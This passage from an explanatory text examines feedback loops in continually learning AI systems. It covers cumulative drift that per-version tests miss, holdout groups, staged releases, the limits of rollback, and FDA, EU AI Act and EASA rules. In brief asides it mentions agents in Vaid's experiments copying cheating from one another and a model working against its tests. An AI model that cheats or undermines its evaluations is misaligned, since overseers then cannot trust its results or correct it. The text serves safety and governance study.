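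| Periodic updates, with a test before each | Each version met the standard on the test data | A full test of every version, and comparisons with a fixed older one | Repeated testing, and slower fixes | Small accepted changes add up |
| Automatic updates within fixed bounds | The bounded quantity stays within its limits, whatever the data | Proof or tests that every setting inside the bounds is safe, and that moving between them is too | Bounds narrow enough to check may leave little to learn | The bounds cover the wrong quantity |
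| Unrestricted online learning | Only what an analysis of the coupled system can prove | Reliable equations for the environment and the update law | Constant monitoring, with someone ready to intervene | Drift, bursts or deliberate manipulation of the data |

The coupled system can keep changing after the weights are frozen. In the opinion model from the first section, a recommender that never changes still drives opinions to extremes. An agent with frozen weights can also keep learning through its notes. An operator therefore has to choose an arrangement for each feedback loop separately.

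In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) recommend that the operator of a language model first put new information into a memory outside the model, where the operator can correct or delete it. The operator would change the weights less often, only for patterns that have proved stable, and would repeat earlier tests to check that the model keeps its old abilities. The paper is a conceptual argument and does not test this approach.

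Automatic updates within bounds need more evidence than they appear to, because a test of one combination of settings supports a claim about that combination only. Three adjustable settings with ten possible values each give 1,000 combinations, and twenty such settings give 10²⁰. Testing every combination would still miss instability caused by switching between them, like that of the pair of matrices in the first section.

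### Why testing each version is not enough

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 2% of risky questions. The operator tests each new version on 2,000 fresh questions and rejects any version whose measured rate is more than one percentage point above the previous version's. The operator needs some tolerance because the difference between two such measurements has a standard error of about 0.44 points even when the versions are equally safe.

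If every update raises the true rate by half a point, most updates will pass. After twenty accepted updates, the rate will be 12%. A comparison with the original version would show a ten-point difference, more than twelve times its standard error, and would need no more data than the usual test.

Repeated attempts also weaken a test. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and a developer submits twenty such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Keeping the overall chance at 5% would require a test strict enough that each unsafe version has only about a 0.26% chance of passing. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of safety when more versions were rejected before it.

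The model may also influence the data that the operator uses to test it. Suppose half of an assistant's users are experts, 80% of whom are satisfied, and half are beginners, 40% of whom are satisfied. Overall, 60% of users are satisfied. If half of the beginners stop using the assistant, and 40% of the remaining beginners are satisfied, the overall rate rises to 67%, although the assistant has not improved for anyone.

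Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a fixed dataset and a fresh one that represents changed conditions. The fixed set doesn't change when users leave, but it slowly goes out of date, and developers may tune the model to it. The fresh set is current, but if it comes from live traffic, the model has already influenced it. An operator therefore also needs data from people the current model doesn't serve. The simulated histories that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose can reveal some problems earlier.

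### Checks on the whole loop

*A cumulative limit* restricts how much the system may differ from a fixed reference version. Abbas and colleagues suggest measuring how often an update changes the type of outcome, for example from answering a request to refusing it. Their measure compares each version only with the one before. If each update changes the outcome for a different 1% of requests, the measure is always 1%, but after thirty updates the outcome has changed for 30% of requests. An operator who instead compared each version with the original, and set a limit of 5%, would stop after five updates. The measure does not detect changes in the content of answers, so the operator has to score those as well.

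A cumulative limit is a form of projection, so learning stops at the boundary until someone moves the reference. If each accepted version automatically becomes the new reference, the operator is again limiting only single updates. Moving the reference should therefore require as thorough a review as the original release.

*A holdout population* is a random group of users who stay on an older model. It can reveal slow effects that ordinary comparisons miss. Let x measure, from 0 to 1, how far programmers have stopped checking a model's code, and let θ be the level that the current version would eventually lead to. Their habits change slowly:

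x(t+1) = 0.99x(t) + 0.01θ(t)

Suppose x starts at 0, and the operator releases a new version every ten rounds, raising θ by 0.1 each time. During those ten rounds, the operator compares the new version with the previous one on random groups of users. The operator measures a difference of about 0.01 each time, and the ten differences add up to only 0.10. But by round 100, x has reached 0.40, because habits keep changing after each comparison ends. A holdout group that stayed at θ = 0 throughout would still have x = 0, so comparing it with the other users would reveal the whole effect.

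Holdout users miss improvements, and if an update fixes a security flaw, the operator has to add the fix to the old version too. The holdout and updated groups must not influence each other. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheating from one another's records, so a holdout group with access to those records would have been affected too. Comparison with a group on an older model measures only the effect of later updates. To measure the effect of the original model, the operator needs a group without any model.

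*Staged release* gives an update to a small share of users before everyone else. A fault that affects one user in 3,000 reaches about three people in a first stage of 10,000, instead of about 333 in a population of a million. This works well for faults that appear quickly, but it can miss feedback that grows with the share of users who have the update.

In the traffic example from the first section, the delay was 10 − 1.5θ minutes when all drivers saw the forecast, and repeated retraining diverged. If only half of them see it and the others don't react, the delay is 10 − 0.75θ and retraining converges. Retraining converges as long as fewer than two-thirds of drivers see the forecast, so a staged release could look stable at 10%, 30% and 60% and then diverge when everyone sees it. The operator can predict this by estimating the feedback strength at each stage. A value of −0.15 at 10% suggests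 −1.5 for everyone, provided that the effect is proportional to the number of drivers who see the forecast.

*Monitoring parameter movement* can reveal a problem while performance still looks good. In the drifting regulator, the error shrank while the gain moved towards instability. For a neural network, the size of a movement is a poor guide to behaviour, but the consistency of its direction is informative. After 100 updates of equal size, the parameters are typically about ten steps from where they started if the directions were unrelated, and 100 steps away if the directions were the same. If the distance grows almost in proportion to the number of updates, something is steadily moving the parameters in one direction. The cause may be useful learning, but the operator should investigate it.

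### What restoring the old weights leaves behind

Operators often plan to undo a bad update by restoring the previous version, which resets the weights at once but changes users' behaviour only gradually. In the programming example, suppose a version with θ = 1 runs for 100 rounds from x = 0, raising x to 0.63. If the operator then discovers a fault and restores the version with θ = 0, x takes 69 rounds to halve and 413 to fall below 0.01. Until then, the old version serves people who check its code less than the users in its original tests did.

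Some changes caused by a faulty update never reverse, even if the operator restores the earlier weights exactly. In the opinion model, a user whose opinion starts at 0.48 drifts towards 0. If a faulty update shows this user content at 1 just once, the opinion rises to 0.53. Because the opinion is now above 0.5, the restored recommender shows the user content at 1 from then on, which moves the opinion towards 1.

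Rolling back an agent leaves more effects in place because agents act outside their own records. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents with lasting memory, permissions and other stored state, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". If an operator deletes a false memory, a summary or skill the agent derived from it may survive. Deleting the memory also doesn't cancel a purchase the agent made because of it.

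For a rollback to work, the operator has to save the agent's weights, memory, permissions and data logs, and record which version produced each entry. Otherwise, the next version may be trained on data that the faulty one shaped. Restoring a backup can't reverse a payment or unsend an email, so the operator has to control those actions before the agent takes them.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

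US and European regulators of medical devices and high-risk AI let developers get approval for some changes in advance. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a *predetermined change control plan* as part of a manufacturer's application to market a medical device. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make each listed change without a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a change still needs a new application if it falls outside the plan or fails the plan's acceptance criteria.

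Discussing the December 2024 version of the guidance, Baumhardt (2025) reports in *Small Change* that the FDA wants the plan to cover a limited number of changes, each specific enough to verify and validate. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) adds that manufacturers must say whether updates are automatic or need human action, and whether they apply to all devices or vary with the patient or clinic. Local updates require more testing because they create more versions. If 200 hospitals each adapt a device four times, there are 800 versions to check in a year.

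Article 15 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and take measures against any such loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines feedback loops more broadly, as a model's outputs influencing the distribution of its data. The difference could matter for cases like the cancer model in an earlier section, which was accurate after retraining but still harmful. It is unclear whether a rule about biased outputs would cover that loop.

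The Act also allows planned learning. Under Article 43, a change does not count as a substantial modification, and so does not require a new assessment, if the provider determined it in advance at the initial assessment and documented it. Under *Recital 128*, other changes do require a new assessment if they may affect the system's compliance or if its intended purpose changes. According to another recital, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, monitoring after release is key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn.

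As of December 2026, the rule on feedback loops does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rule until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The regulation did not defer Article 43 in the same way, but assessments under that article check compliance with requirements that were deferred.

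A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A commercial system that learns only in ways its original design allowed might therefore remain exempt for years.

European aviation regulators are stricter about learning in operation. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency states that "at this stage" it does not permit online learning during operations in certified environments. Developers must train models offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. The NASA aircraft that learned in flight were experimental.

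The European specifications are still a proposal. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's 2026 draft concept paper extends the agency's technical guidance to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. Developers can use reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze the model before release, so this extension does not imply permission to learn in flight.

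### Is feedback the danger or the remedy?

Some people who work on AI safety argue that feedback itself makes AI more dangerous. An open-loop system, like the boiler on a timer in the first section, relies on a person to improve it, and that person can refuse to make a harmful change. On this view, governments should restrict AI that can change its own behaviour without a training process that involves people.

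The restriction is hard to define, because almost every useful system responds to its surroundings to some degree. A chatbot with frozen weights still uses feedback when it reads a user's reply. Factories have used neural networks in closed-loop control for decades, with limits on how far and how fast the controller may move each setting. The restriction would have to distinguish such systems from those that can find new ways to pursue a goal.

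Others argue that developers cannot keep a learning model aligned without feedback, especially if AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. Even if a developer sets a model's values carefully at the start, small errors may grow with each update, just as a spacecraft would miss Mars without course corrections. The developer therefore has to keep measuring how far the model has moved from its intended values and correcting it. This can work even if the starting values are slightly wrong and the developer knows only roughly how learning changes them.

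A small example shows what the two arguments depend on. Let m be a model's departure from its intended behaviour, positive if the model is too compliant and negative if it is too cautious. Suppose that without correction m grows by 10% each round, and that after each round the developer can subtract 0.3 times the measured departure.

| Correction | Result |
|---|---|
| None | m grows by 10% a round |
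| Based on the current departure | m shrinks by 20% a round |
| Based on the departure five rounds earlier | m swings between too compliant and too cautious, and the swings grow by about 3% a round |
| In the wrong direction, because the test rewards the fault | m grows by 40% a round |

The case for feedback assumes that tests can detect misalignment, that corrections push the model in the right direction and arrive soon enough, and that the model does not work against the tests. If the tests cover only some of the model's values, departures in the others can still grow by 10% a round.

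The case against automatic feedback depends on people judging a model's behaviour more accurately than an automatic error signal measures it, and on departures from the intended behaviour growing slowly enough for people to correct them. People rated, tried and approved a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered them, so human involvement alone does not ensure that the error signal reduces these departures rather than increasing them.

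The two arguments are partly about different feedback loops. Critics of feedback worry that a system will use results to pursue its own objective more effectively, while supporters want developers to use results to correct that objective. Updating the system periodically, with a test before each update, can address both concerns. The developer can pause the model's learning during the tests, which removes the delay between measuring the model and correcting it. But users keep adapting during the tests, so the corrected model may return to people whose habits have changed.
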